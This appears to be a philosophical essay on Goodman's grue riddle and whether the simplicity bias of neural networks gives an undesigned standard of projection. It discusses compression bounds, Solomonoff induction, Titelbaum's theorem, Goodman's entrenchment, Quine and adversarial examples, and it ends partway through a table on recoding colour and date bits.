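Compressing labels is closer to Goodman's problem than compressing raw files, since a learner has to project from labelled cases to unlabelled ones. Goldblum and colleagues compressed labels by storing a compressed copy of a trained network and, for each example, only the information needed to correct the network's prediction. With two equally common classes, a label normally takes one bit. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the label takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. On most of the tabular datasets they tried, and on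 CIFAR-10 and a similar collection with 100 categories, the network and the corrections together took far less space than the labels alone.

Their most striking experiment deliberately used a kind of network unsuited to the data. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, which makes sense when neighbouring pixels belong together. The researchers gave such networks tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per feature, so which pixels were next to each other meant nothing. The networks still predicted well.

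To explain this, they used a bound on the error a learner will make on new cases:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

Here K is the number of bits needed to describe the trained network, *n* is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 100,000 examples and δ = 5%, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits will do at most 6 percentage points worse on new cases than in training, and one that needs 8,000 bits will do at most 17 points worse. For the tables, the bound came close to the networks' actual error. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple solutions explains nearly all of the networks' success there.

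This is good evidence that the bias is useful well outside the domain an architecture was built for. It helps less with the emeralds, because the bound assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Emeralds first examined after *t* are, by definition, missing from the sample, so the bound does not guarantee that either forecast will come true. Goldblum and colleagues add two cautions. Nobody can prove mathematically that all real datasets are like the ones they tested. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many short algorithms.

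### Language models before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues next tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models, released in 2020, on number sequences. They generated the sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position *i* by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability the models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and the largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

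GPT-3 had been trained on an enormous amount of human text, and people write simple sequences more often than complicated ones. So the researchers repeated the test with GPT-2, an earlier model, using random weights. It produced a million ten-symbol sequences of 0s and 1s. This time they scored each sequence by the length of the shortest unit that gives the sequence when repeated, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. Untrained models also produced low-scoring sequences exponentially more often than high-scoring ones.

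With 100 symbols, the untrained models' output was barely distinguishable from coin flips. Each average below comes from 100,000 sequences, and random sequences average 98.36.

| GPT-2 version | Average complexity, untrained | Average complexity, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The untrained averages are below chance, and with so many sequences the difference is far too consistent to be luck. But it is only 0.36 out of 98.36, the same drop a model would show if about one sequence in 270 were a single repeated symbol and the rest were coin flips. Training lowered the average by 37 to 52 points, so in the Base model the random weights account for only about 1% of the total fall.

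The premise that nobody chose the bias therefore looks weaker for language models than for the seven-input networks. Language models have a small preference before training, but most of the preference in the finished model comes from text written by people who already spoke in terms of green.

### Simpler learners with the same preference

Wilson argues against the idea that the success of large networks is a mystery peculiar to them. Networks with more weights than training examples can memorize random labels, yet they generalize well when trained on real ones. Wilson explains this with what he calls soft inductive biases, which favor some solutions without ruling any out.

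His main example is a polynomial, a sum of powers of *x* in which each power has its own adjustable weight:

*y* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² + … + *w*₁₅*x*¹⁵

Training fits the weights to the data under a penalty that grows with the power of *x*. If the penalty doubles at each step, it is 512 times as large for a given weight on *x*¹⁰ as for the same weight on *x*. When the data lie on a straight line, infinitely many settings of the weights fit, and the one with the smallest penalty uses only the first two terms. Wilson compared this learner with a second-power polynomial and an unpenalized fifteenth-power one on three problems of different difficulty. The penalized version did as well as or better than both at every amount of data. A version with 150 powers can fit pure noise perfectly and still find simple curves in structured data, much as large networks do.

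This supports the claim that the bias recurs, but it is awkward for the claim that nobody designed it. The polynomial fit favours simple curves because Wilson wrote a penalty on complicated ones, and he based it on powers of *x* rather than some other quantity. A sceptic could say that Wilson built in the standard of simplicity. The argument for an undesigned standard has to rest on networks, where the bias appears without such a penalty.

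Wilson does describe network evidence that fits this view better. Convolutional networks are designed so that shifting an image should shift their response in the same way, though in practice their processing breaks this rule slightly. Transformers have no such rule built in, yet after training on images they can follow it more closely than convolutional networks do. Wilson attributes this to a general preference for solutions that compress well, since a symmetry like this one lets a network describe the data more briefly. Engineers did not build the symmetry into the transformer, but the training images had it.

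Wilson also reports that, after training, networks with more weights often compress to a smaller size than networks with fewer. He says the reason is an open question. One clue is that adding weights increases the share of settings in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. A network in a flat region does not need precise weights, so it can be stored in fewer bits. Wilson infers that good predictions do not require the special tendencies of gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues later measured a gap between gradient descent and random fits, which complicates this inference.

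Wilson's version of the error bound gives each solution a prior probability based on its Kolmogorov complexity in "a fixed programming language". He points out that the bound holds for any prior, though a prior badly matched to the learner makes it looser. A grue speaker who fixed a prior in her own language before seeing the data would therefore also get a valid bound.

### Small weights and short programs

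So far the evidence linking networks to Kolmogorov complexity has consisted of a one-sided bound and experiments with scores that stand in for that complexity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a much tighter link. The paper starts from weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. This usually improves predictions on new cases, and Musat proposes that it does so by favouring short programs.

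The theorem measures the size of a network's weights by raising each to a power *p* (squaring them, if *p* is 2), adding up the results and dividing by δ^*p*, where δ is now the smallest non-zero weight the network may have. If every weight is 0, δ or −δ, this just counts the non-zero weights. Write N(*f*) for the smallest size of any network that computes *f*. Then

N(*f*) ≈ K(*f*) / log₂ K(*f*),

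and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(*f*) goes to infinity.

The proof converts between networks and programs. A program can describe a network with N non-zero weights by listing each weight's position, which takes about log₂ N bits, and its value, which takes a few more. The full description takes about N log₂ N bits, so a function with high Kolmogorov complexity cannot have a network with very small weights. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a grid of weights. Each non-zero entry can store about log₂ K bits because it could be in many different places. A fixed set of extra weights reads the pattern and runs the program.

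Several assumptions limit what this shows about ordinary networks:

- The network must be able to repeat the same block of layers as often as it likes, with memory that grows as it runs. This allows it to carry out any program, whereas most networks stop after a fixed number of layers.
- Each weight must be a multiple of δ and stay below a fixed maximum.
- The theorem concerns the smallest network that computes the function. It does not show that training finds it.

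The theorem also holds only in the limit, with no fixed error term, and convergence can be slow. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the grid in Musat's proof would need about 375,000. At a trillion bits, the grid would still need about twice as many as the formula gives. A better construction might close the gap sooner. The paper is a preprint, and Musat used AI tools to help construct the proofs but reports that every idea the tools proposed was checked.

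The theorem gives little support to the premise about random weights. Musat found that among very wide networks of this kind with independently drawn weights, either networks with small weights almost never occur or almost all the networks never produce any output. The preference for short programs must then come from weight decay, which engineers add deliberately, or from other parts of training that keep weights small. Engineers add weight decay to improve predictions, not to favor short programs, so it is at most a partial exception to "nobody chose".

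The theorem also involves a choice of machine. Musat defines K(*f*) on one fixed general-purpose machine, and the network that runs stored programs contains an interpreter for it. The theorem holds for every such machine, because switching to another changes K by at most a constant, which becomes negligible as K goes to infinity. The smallest weight size N(*f*) is defined without reference to a machine, but the network design plays the same role. Musat fixes the alphabet of input symbols, the allowed weights and the way the network reads its memory, and these choices affect how much weight each function needs.

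For long enough programs, such choices have a negligible effect on the ratio, but they can still affect a comparison between two particular functions. If one function has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits and another 1,000,100, the theorem doesn't determine which needs smaller weights, because both ratios can be close to 1 whichever does. Green and grue forecasts are both short, and they differ only by the few bits it takes to name the date *t* and switch colours. Musat grants that on finite data one could choose a programming language to fit any measure of simplicity, and a mineralogist only ever has finite data.

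## The view that the bias depends on a chosen language

The case for an undesigned standard assumed that Kolmogorov complexity is nearly the same in every general-purpose language. If that assumption fails for hypotheses as short as the emerald forecasts, a network's preference for simple functions is only a preference for functions with short descriptions in some particular language. A grue speaker can then ask why that language should count for more than hers.

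### What the invariance theorem guarantees

A programming language is universal if it can express every computation that a computer can carry out. The invariance theorem says that for any two universal languages U and V there is a number *c* such that, for every object *x*,

|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program written in U that reads any V program and runs it. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for *x* gives a U program for *x*, so K_U(*x*) is at most K_V(*x*) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument with the languages exchanged gives the reverse bound, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on *x*, so the same *c* works for every object.

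As with Musat's theorem, the constant matters little for very long descriptions but can decide between two short forecasts. Suppose that U has 32 symbols, so each takes five bits. Its programs can print *g* for green and *b* for blue, repeat a symbol with ×, and let a spare letter stand for a longer string. V is identical except that the letter *z* already stands for the whole grue forecast. Assume that the obvious programs are also the shortest:

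| Forecast for 2,000 emeralds | Shortest program in U | Shortest program in V |
|---|---|---|
| Green | g×2000 (30 bits) | g×2000 (30 bits) |
| Grue | g×1000b×1000 (60 bits) | z (5 bits) |

Adding "z=g×1000b×1000;" to the start of a V program turns it into a U program. This prefix takes 15 symbols, or 75 bits, so the theorem holds with *c* = 75. But if probability falls as 2^(−K), U makes the green forecast 2^30 (about a billion) times as probable as the grue one, while V makes the grue forecast 2^25 (about 34 million) times as probable as the green one. The two languages therefore give the mineralogist opposite forecasts, even though the complexities they assign never differ by more than 75 bits.

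A grue speaker would call U rigged because it has single symbols for green and blue, just as we might call V rigged.

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg explains in *Solomonoff induction* that it matters whether we choose the languages or the sequence first. If we fix two languages and then study longer and longer sequences, the complexities in the two languages, each divided by the length of the sequence, approach each other. If we fix a sequence and then choose the languages, the complexities can differ by any amount, since one language may have a symbol for that sequence. The second case applies to a mineralogist with one finite notebook of observations.

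### Solomonoff induction

The most ambitious attempt to turn short programs into a method of prediction is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Imagine feeding random bits to a universal machine U that prints its output symbol by symbol and never erases anything. The probability that the output begins with the sequence *x* is

λ_U(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *y*) over all minimal programs *y* that make U print *x* first.

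A program is minimal here if no shorter initial part of it also produces output beginning with *x*. As in the coding theorem, sequences with short programs get high probabilities. The probability that the next symbol after *x* is 1 equals λ_U(*x* followed by 1) divided by λ_U(*x*).

If a computable process generates the sequence, even one that involves chance, the method's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Mingard and colleagues think neural networks resemble this method because both allow every hypothesis in principle and give exponentially more weight to simpler ones.

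However, the predictions depend on U. Sterkenburg describes a theorem that the predictor is equivalent to a weighted average of a very large family of hypotheses, and choosing the machine amounts to choosing the starting weights. Any computable choice of positive weights corresponds to some universal machine, so a grue speaker can choose a machine that gives grue a heavy starting weight.

The theorem also weakens the link to simplicity. Replacing the fair random bits with biased ones gives the same family of predictors. If each bit has a 90% chance of being 1, a program of ten ones has a probability of about 0.35, while an equally long program of ten zeros has a probability of one in ten billion. The method's reliability comes from giving some weight to every hypothesis in the family, and Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to that explanation.

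### Every predictor has a simplicity bias

The proof that networks rarely compute complex functions assigns shorter codewords to more probable functions. The same method works for any probability distribution. If a forecaster gives grue a probability of 1/2 and green a probability of 1/1,024, grue gets a one-bit codeword and green a ten-bit one. Grue is then the simpler hypothesis in that code, and the forecaster prefers it.

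Sterkenburg concludes that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length and so has some simplicity bias. Saying that a learner has a simplicity bias therefore doesn't distinguish it from other learners until we specify the code. He finds the claim that a learner approximates Solomonoff induction just as easy to satisfy. For any computable method, someone can design a universal machine that, within a given time limit, emulates only that method. Relative to that machine, the method is an approximation of Solomonoff induction.

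This shapes his reading of Mingard and colleagues. He finds it interesting, and possibly significant, that networks behave as if they had a prior resembling that of a popular compression algorithm, and that this prior generally matches real data. But he says that treating this prior as a stand-in for "the" universal simplicity prior "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". He sees the discovery of the bias as a starting point, since researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it suits.

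The measurements are still informative, because Mingard and colleagues did not derive their encoding from the network. By the Lempel-Ziv score, some networks do have a stronger simplicity bias than others. But this gives a grue speaker no reason to change her forecast, because she would run the same compression algorithm on a file in which 1 means grue.

### Agreement in the long run

Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the choice of machine matters less as evidence accumulates. One can make this precise by assigning each prediction a loss of log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. A certain and correct prediction has zero loss, and a prediction that gave the outcome a probability of one half has a loss of one bit. If a weighted average of hypotheses starts by giving one of them a weight of *w*, its total loss never exceeds that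 hypothesis's by more than log₂(1/*w*) bits, however long the sequence.

If a predictor starts with a weight of 2^(−30) on "all emeralds are green", and the hypothesis is true, its total log loss is at most 30 bits. Each prediction that gives green a probability of one half or less adds at least one bit, so the predictor can make at most 30 such predictions, however many emeralds it sees.

This guarantee is strong, but it leaves open when those occasions come, and the first emerald after *t* may be one of them. A green emerald after *t* would rule out the grue hypothesis with that date, but the mineralogist needs a forecast before seeing it. Sterkenburg adds that for any two Solomonoff predictors, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

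A further difficulty is that no computer can run Solomonoff induction. The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Take any predictor that a computer can run, ask it for a forecast, and write down whichever symbol it gives a probability of at most one half. Then ask for the next forecast and do the same again. Consider a predictor that sets the probability of a 1 at

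(number of ones so far + 1) / (number of symbols so far + 2).

Suppose a predictor first gives 1 a probability of 1/2, and we write 1. It then gives 1 a probability of 2/3, so we write 0. The probability of 1 returns to 1/2, and we write 1 again. If this continues, we get the obvious pattern 101010…, yet the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above one half. Every computable predictor fails in this way on some computable sequence, so no computable predictor is reliable on all computable sequences.

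Defenders answer that computers can run approximations, for instance by limiting how long each program may run. As Sterkenburg reports, Neth argued in 2023 that this answer and the appeal to the long run undermine each other. Only the exact predictors are guaranteed to converge, and no computer can run them. Two computable approximations may disagree forever, even on data from a computable process. A defender can therefore answer the complaint about the choice of machine or the complaint about computability, but not both.

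Neural networks are computable, so Solomonoff's convergence guarantee does not cover them. Two networks with different priors may still come to agree, but something they share would have to explain the agreement.

### How fast descriptions grow

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies differently in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, suggesting that languages be compared by how quickly descriptions lengthen as problems get larger. Let *n* be the number of bits needed to specify one case, and let κ_L(*n*) be the most bits that language L needs to describe any hypothesis in a given class about such cases. A language with words for grue and bleen but not for green and blue might make descriptions ten times as long, or only a fixed number of bits longer if the speaker defines green once and reuses the definition. Neither increase changes whether κ_L(*n*) grows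 moderately or exponentially.

Some differences between languages do change how fast a description grows with the number of inputs. Aaronson mentions languages that allow only two levels of nesting, and the logical format in which parity needs 64 clauses for seven inputs is one. For 20 inputs, parity needs 2^19 = 524,288 clauses in that format but only 19 operations in a language with a symbol for "exactly one of these two". Someone limited to the clauses would find parity extremely complicated, and Aaronson would attribute this to the format's weaker expressive power, not to an arbitrary choice of words.

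He calls grue a "small-*n* effect", which matters less as learning problems become more complicated. He also grants that vocabulary could matter when we use Occam's razor to predict the colour of emeralds, and that his point does not solve the riddle. He thinks that why green goes with "the grain of the world" and grue goes against it is more a question about the world than about human concepts.

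The reply helps in comparing hypotheses of very different lengths, but not in comparing a hypothesis with its grue-like variant. Adding "until *t*, and the opposite afterwards" to a rule that needs a million bits adds perhaps a few dozen more, and the addition is the same size however long the original rule is. The difference in length between the two hypotheses therefore doesn't grow with the size of the problem, and a change of language can still reverse which one is shorter.

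### The search for a natural machine

If some universal machine were the natural one, the choice would no longer be arbitrary. Müller (2009), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to settle the matter by looking at how machines emulate one another, on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to emulate. His process starts with any universal machine, which receives random bits until they happen to make it emulate another one. That machine then receives random bits, and the process continues in the same way. If the share of time the process spends at each machine settles to a fixed value, that share could serve as the machine's weight.

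Suppose there are only two machines, U and V. At each step, U switches to emulating V with probability 1/4, and V switches to emulating U with probability 1/2. In the long run the moves in the two directions must balance, so U gets a weight of 2/3 and V gets 1/3, without anyone having to decide which machine is natural.

For the set of all universal machines, though, Müller proved that no such stable weights exist. The process is transient: it eventually leaves any given machine and does not come back. He took this to suggest that eliminating the additive constant is impossible in principle. Restricting the set of machines can restore stable weights, as the two-machine case shows, but the restriction then needs a justification.

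Müller's process penalizes machines that are hard to emulate, but not machines that are bad at emulating others. An Alignment Forum post on stationary algorithmic probability points out that penalizing both defeats one of Müller's two arguments. Two other researchers then extended the negative result to other rules for moving between machines. These results rule out the most obvious definition of a natural machine, though not every possible one.

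Müller later stopped looking for a single distribution. *Law without law* (2019), in which he tries to derive features of physics from what an observer will see next, uses a set of distributions that agree in the long run. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but these distributions can still disagree about a short record, which is all the mineralogist has.

### Evidence needs a list of preferred properties

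Program length is not the only measure of simplicity that depends on language. Suppose a scientist measures *y* at *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and finds *y* = *x* each time. The curve *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) also fits these points, but at *x* = 4 it gives 28 instead of 4. Now suppose a colleague records the quantity *z* = *y* − *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). Her four readings are the same as his. In her terms, the complicated curve is the straight line *z* = *x*, and his straight line is *z* = *x* − *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). If both choose the simplest curve, they make different predictions. The same kind of substitution works for any two curves through the same points. Philosophers have discussed simplicity in connection with grue since at least Priest's *Gruesome Simplicity* (1976).

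Dropping simplicity and asking directly which hypothesis the evidence favours doesn't avoid the problem, as Titelbaum (2010) proved in *Not Enough There There*. He considers a relation that holds when a body of evidence favours one hypothesis over another, regardless of who holds the evidence. The relation must sometimes hold when logic alone doesn't settle the matter, since most everyday evidence is of this kind. Suppose the relation also treats all properties alike. Then it cannot favour either of two hypotheses if exchanging two predicates turns the first into the second and leaves the evidence unchanged. Titelbaum proved that a relation that treats all properties alike can never hold when logic alone doesn't settle the matter.

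The proof constructs a language in which such an exchange is possible. A small version for emeralds needs three basic predicates, P, Q and R, which describe the whole collection of stones:

| Were all emeralds before *t* green? | Next emerald | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | green | no | yes | yes |
| yes | blue | yes | no | yes |
| yes | another colour | yes | yes | yes |
| no | green | no | yes | no |
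| no | blue | yes | no | no |
| no | another colour | the three remaining combinations | | |

(An unrelated property, such as the weight of the first stone, can divide the last row into three.) In this language, "the next emerald is green" becomes "Q and not P", and "the next emerald is blue" becomes "P and not Q". The evidence that all earlier emeralds were green becomes "R, and either P or Q". Exchanging P and Q swaps the two forecasts but leaves the evidence the same.

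When one hypothesis covers more of the basic possibilities than the other, Titelbaum uses unrelated properties to divide some possibilities more finely until both hypotheses cover the same number. He then pairs each possibility under one hypothesis with a possibility under the other, and defines new predicates so that swapping two of them swaps the members of every pair. The construction works for nearly any two hypotheses that the evidence does not logically settle.

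So any method that favours green over blue here must prefer some properties before it receives any evidence. Titelbaum pictures the evidence as a circle drawn on a map of possible worlds. The circle excludes the worlds outside it, but any ranking of the worlds inside must have existed before it was drawn. The odds of green over grue among random networks are likewise set before any evidence arrives.

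Some philosophers, following David Lewis, hold that certain properties are natural in a sense that does not depend on us, and that these are the ones to project. Titelbaum allows that this may be so but asks how anyone could find out which properties they are. If people work out the list from their evidence, the procedure they use already favours some hypotheses over others, so his theorem applies to it too, and it must have favoured some properties from the start. Adjusting the list and one's judgements about evidence to each other doesn't help, because if everyone arrives at the correct result from any starting point, the adjustment process itself must favour certain properties.

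A trained network is a procedure of this kind, since it takes in data and produces forecasts. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect every useful network to have a bias that does not come entirely from the data, but no reason to think that one network's preferred properties are the right ones.

Titelbaum sees three ways out. The first is that we know the special properties without any evidence. He thinks this is hard to maintain, because predicates that seem artificial can be projectible. "At home" applied to three different places during his years as a graduate student, yet he could safely predict that he would be at home at the end of the day. The second is that evidence objectively favours some hypotheses but nobody can ever determine which. A defender of the network standard could accept this and hold that networks happen to prefer the right properties, but then nobody could use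 the bias to show a grue speaker that she is wrong. The third, which Titelbaum himself suggests, is to give up the objective relation and let what evidence favours depend on features of the agent, such as her native language. A network's prior would then act as its native language, and the green forecast would be better only relative to learners that share that prior.

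## The view that the bias is an inherited custom

People inherit their native language from earlier speakers, without comparing it to the alternatives. Goodman thought we inherit standards of projection in much the same way, and he based his solution to the new riddle of induction on this. If a network's prior acts as its native language, his solution suggests that engineers passed on their habits of projection to the network through the designs they chose to keep.

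### Entrenchment

In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman starts from the record of what people have actually projected. To project a hypothesis, in his sense, is to adopt it when some of its cases have supported it, none has contradicted it, and others are still undecided. Before *t*, both emerald hypotheses meet these conditions, but people have adopted only the green one, and Goodman counts only actual adoptions.

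A predicate's entrenchment is how often people have projected it or any predicate that applies to the same things. "Green" therefore shares its entrenchment with the French "vert". Goodman says that the class of things becomes entrenched, not the word, so renaming makes no difference. A grue speaker who writes the history of English-speaking science in her own vocabulary will need a date to define the class of green things, but she will still find that these scientists projected it just as often as our histories report.

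Entrenchment then decides between rivals. Two hypotheses conflict if they make incompatible predictions about some case. One overrides the other if it is better entrenched and does not conflict with a hypothesis that is better entrenched still. A hypothesis is projectible if it has favourable cases, no counterexamples and some unexamined cases, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. Both emerald hypotheses contain the word "emerald", so only "green" and "grue" need to be compared. The green hypothesis overrides the grue one because "green" is better entrenched.

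If two rivals are about equally entrenched, neither is projectible, and people have to wait for more evidence. A counterexample also refutes a hypothesis no matter how entrenched it is. If the first emerald examined after *t* is blue, "all emeralds are green" is false.

A rule that only favoured old predicates would keep science from adopting new ones such as "radioactive", which had no record when physicists first used it. Goodman answers that a new predicate can inherit entrenchment from a parent, a predicate that applies to classes of things, including the class the new predicate picks out. Suppose someone draws a few red marbles from a bag that nobody has opened before. Nobody has ever projected "marble in this bag", but people have often projected its parent "bagful of marbles", which applies to the contents of this bag among other collections. For instance, they have predicted that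 every bagful in a certain stack is all one colour. The predicate "marble drawn from this bag before *t*, or pebble picked up later" is equally new, but no parent with much of a record applies to the class it picks out, so "marble in this bag" is better entrenched. Inheritance only decides between predicates that have earned about equally little entrenchment of their own.

Goodman regarded all this as a justification of our projections. He adjusted rules and accepted inferences to each other, as the provision for parent predicates shows. A rule that simply preferred old predicates would have ruled out inferences that nobody is prepared to give up, so the rule had to change.

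Goodman did not think the result arbitrary either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, reads him as concluding, somewhat pessimistically, that for all we know entrenchment reflects an accident of history. But Goodman saw no lucky accident to explain, because he thought predicates became right by becoming entrenched. Nor can a person who prefers grue make it entrenched by announcing the preference.

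The drawback is that a community that had projected grue for centuries would be as justified as we are. Under Goodman's rule, the two communities would make opposite forecasts about the first emerald after *t*, and the rule gives neither a reason to change its mind.

### Quine on similarity

In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) tried to explain why people projected green in the first place. He thought that nothing was more basic to thought and language than the sense of similarity. Even learning a word depends on two resemblances, one between the present circumstances and those in which people used the word before, and another between the present sound and the earlier ones.

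An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Some of this sense of similarity must be innate, because an animal for which all stimuli were equally alike could never form a habit. This is the psychological version of the point that a learner needs an inductive bias. Goodman, by contrast, attributed the standard of projectibility to the use of language and denied that it was a fixed part of human cognition.

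Quine appealed to natural selection to explain why an innate sense of similarity fits the world well enough for inductions to succeed. Ancestors whose sense of similarity led them into bad predictions tended to leave fewer descendants. Colour was useful for telling safe food from poisonous, so people inherited a strong tendency to group things by colour. As a result, two green emeralds look more alike to us than a green one and a blue one that are both grue.

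Quine trusted this tendency only so far. Colour matters for finding food, but it is a poor guide to most of the regularities scientists have discovered, and he credited people with "the ingenuity to rise above it". An Australian marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, yet zoologists class it with the kangaroo. In a passage reproduced in the Evolving Thoughts blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes a development from "the immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" to a similarity determined by scientific hypotheses. He expected mature sciences to eventually do without a general notion of similarity.

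Grue poses a difficulty for the appeal to natural selection, because selection has acted only on past cases. An animal whose sense of similarity was going to switch from green to blue at *t* would have eaten just as well as its neighbours up to now. A biologist can reply that such an animal would need some mechanism for registering the date, and that nothing in its ancestry would have produced one. This reply relies on ordinary induction about how bodies work. Quine accepted that reliance because he saw no standpoint outside science from which to do better, and the weak form of the reliability test allows it too. The reply won't persuade someone who projects grue-like predicates throughout biology.

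### Network designs as a record of custom

On this view, engineers tried many network designs and kept those that did well on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with known answers. People chose the cases and, for most collections of images, supplied the answers. Engineers dropped designs that projected in ways people found bizarre, because those designs scored badly. The remaining designs project roughly as people do, so their simplicity bias reflects human custom.

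Nobody has to have intended this, just as nobody has to reason their way into one of Hume's habits.

Human standards have entered the designs at several points. The categories in CIFAR-10, such as cat and truck, are ordinary English categories. Its photographs store three colour values for each point because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. Buckner mentions that many animals have an extra kind, so a bird's plumage may show a mate strong contrasts that people cannot see. A network that learns from ordinary photographs won't project those contrasts, since the photographs leave most of them out.

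The architecture of image networks is a more literal inheritance. According to Buckner, its designers took inspiration from anatomical discoveries in the mammalian visual cortex. For example, max-pooling keeps the strongest response from a group of neighbouring units, imitating cells that detect a feature even when its position changes. The resulting networks are among the best models of how primates recognize objects, and their layers seem to detect the same kinds of features as the monkey visual cortex at comparable depths. If Quine was right about the origin of our sense of similarity, natural selection shaped the cortex and engineers then copied part of it.

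The seven-input networks had random weights and had learned nothing, so on this view the custom enters through their design. Engineers normally avoid the widely spread weights that weaken the bias, partly because networks with such weights predict badly. The strength of the bias in ordinary networks therefore depends partly on which designs people have kept. Its existence is harder to explain this way, because even the badly performing networks that Mingard and colleagues tested had a strong simplicity bias, and nobody had kept them for their predictions.

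Another difficulty is that people do not always supply the answers. Buckner discusses AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. Researchers can check its predictions against laboratory measurements. Scientists already had their own models, built on principles they found intuitive. On its first entry in the main competition, AlphaFold beat the best of these models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Researchers valued it because it fitted the measurements better than their own projections did.

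This favours a version of the view closer to Quine's than to Goodman's. If engineers keep designs because they agree with human verdicts, the bias reflects what people have habitually projected, but if they keep them because they agree with measurements, it reflects what has worked. In the second case, the engineers' choices play the role of natural selection. That gives a better reason to trust the bias, but only for the kinds of problems people have tested, and, as with natural selection, all the tests are in the past.

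### Features that people cannot see

If networks only copied human custom, we would expect them to rely on the same features as people, but adversarial examples show that they often don't. In one well-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Most researchers first assumed that the network had picked up random quirks of its training images, in which case the feature responsible would be useless for predicting anything else.

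Buckner describes the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that upset this assumption. They trained new networks only on adversarial images whose labels looked wrong to people, and these networks did well on ordinary photographs they had not seen. They also removed the features that people cannot recognize from a set of training images. Networks trained on the resulting images were harder to fool but less accurate on natural pictures. The removed features therefore carry real information about the categories. This also explains why an adversarial image made for one network often fools others with different architectures and training sets, which often give it the same wrong label.

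In Goodman's terms, the network has adopted a hypothesis like "things with feature N are cats", where N is one of these hidden features. "Cat" is well entrenched, but N is not entrenched at all. The benchmark explains why the hypothesis is about cats, since people chose the categories and scored the answers, but it doesn't explain the use of N, because a score depends only on the answers. So human custom may settle which questions a network answers without settling how it generalizes to answer them. This weakens the view that the bias records custom but doesn't refute it, because people kept the designs that make N easy to learn.

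The networks are not completely alien either. Buckner reports a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone in which people guessed which labels a computer would give adversarial images. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance.

Quine's argument can't rule out N. As Buckner points out, it gives us a practical reason to trust the similarities that strike us, but it doesn't show that the predicates we find unnatural are unprojectible. Since Quine expected science to leave innate similarity behind, he might have welcomed networks as another starting point.

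But Buckner warns that useful features may be artifacts, patterns that the processing adds, rather than real features of the objects. He once had visual migraines only when cycling through one particular German forest, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged shapes he saw perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but they were not a property of it. Networks that generate images used to produce checkerboard patterns, which contained useful information about where the edges of objects tend to lie. Researchers later traced the patterns to one design choice and corrected it. A preference that comes from a network's design might likewise help with prediction without matching any division in nature.

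### Networks with a different history

To find out whether a feature is an artifact, Buckner suggests training many differently built networks on the same data and seeing which features appear in all of them. He takes this method from sociology, where no single kind of survey is fully trustworthy and researchers put more trust in a result they get from several different methods. He adds that researchers won't know which design choices to vary until they know which features each choice produces.

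The custom view raises a further problem for this method. Convolutional networks and transformers are built very differently, but people kept both because they did well on tests that people set. Agreement between them may therefore be no more independent than the agreement between English and French about green.

A better sample would be networks that people kept for other reasons. Engineers could draw activation functions and layer arrangements at random, or choose designs that run fast on a particular chip, and require only that each network can fit its training examples. They could then give every network the same records of emeralds up to *t* and compare their forecasts for the day after *t*. Varying only the activation function would be a small start if all the candidates are functions that people already use.

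If people's choices put the preference for green into networks, the forecasts should scatter, or at least favour green much less than those of ordinary networks. If the preference comes from the map from weights to functions, most of the forecasts should still be green, although nobody selected these networks for accuracy. A defender of the language view could also explain mostly green forecasts, because all the networks would have received the same numbers for dates and colours. The engineers would have to change those numbers to test that explanation.

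## What happens when the same facts are coded differently

Two binary inputs are enough to show how much a network's forecast depends on the numbers people choose for dates and colours. Suppose a mineralogist wants a network to tell emeralds from sapphires. So far, every green stone has turned out to be an emerald and every blue one a sapphire. She describes each stone with a colour bit *c*, which is 0 for green and 1 for blue, and a date bit *t*, which is 0 if someone examined the stone before the changeover date and 1 otherwise. (From here on, *t* means this bit and not the date itself.)

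Her grue-speaking colleague keeps the date bit but replaces the colour bit with

*g* = *c* XOR *t*,

which is 1 when exactly one of *c* and *t* is 1. A grue stone therefore has *g* = 0 and a bleen stone has *g* = 1.

| Stone | Colour coding (*c*, *t*) | Grue coding (*g*, *t*) | Label in training |
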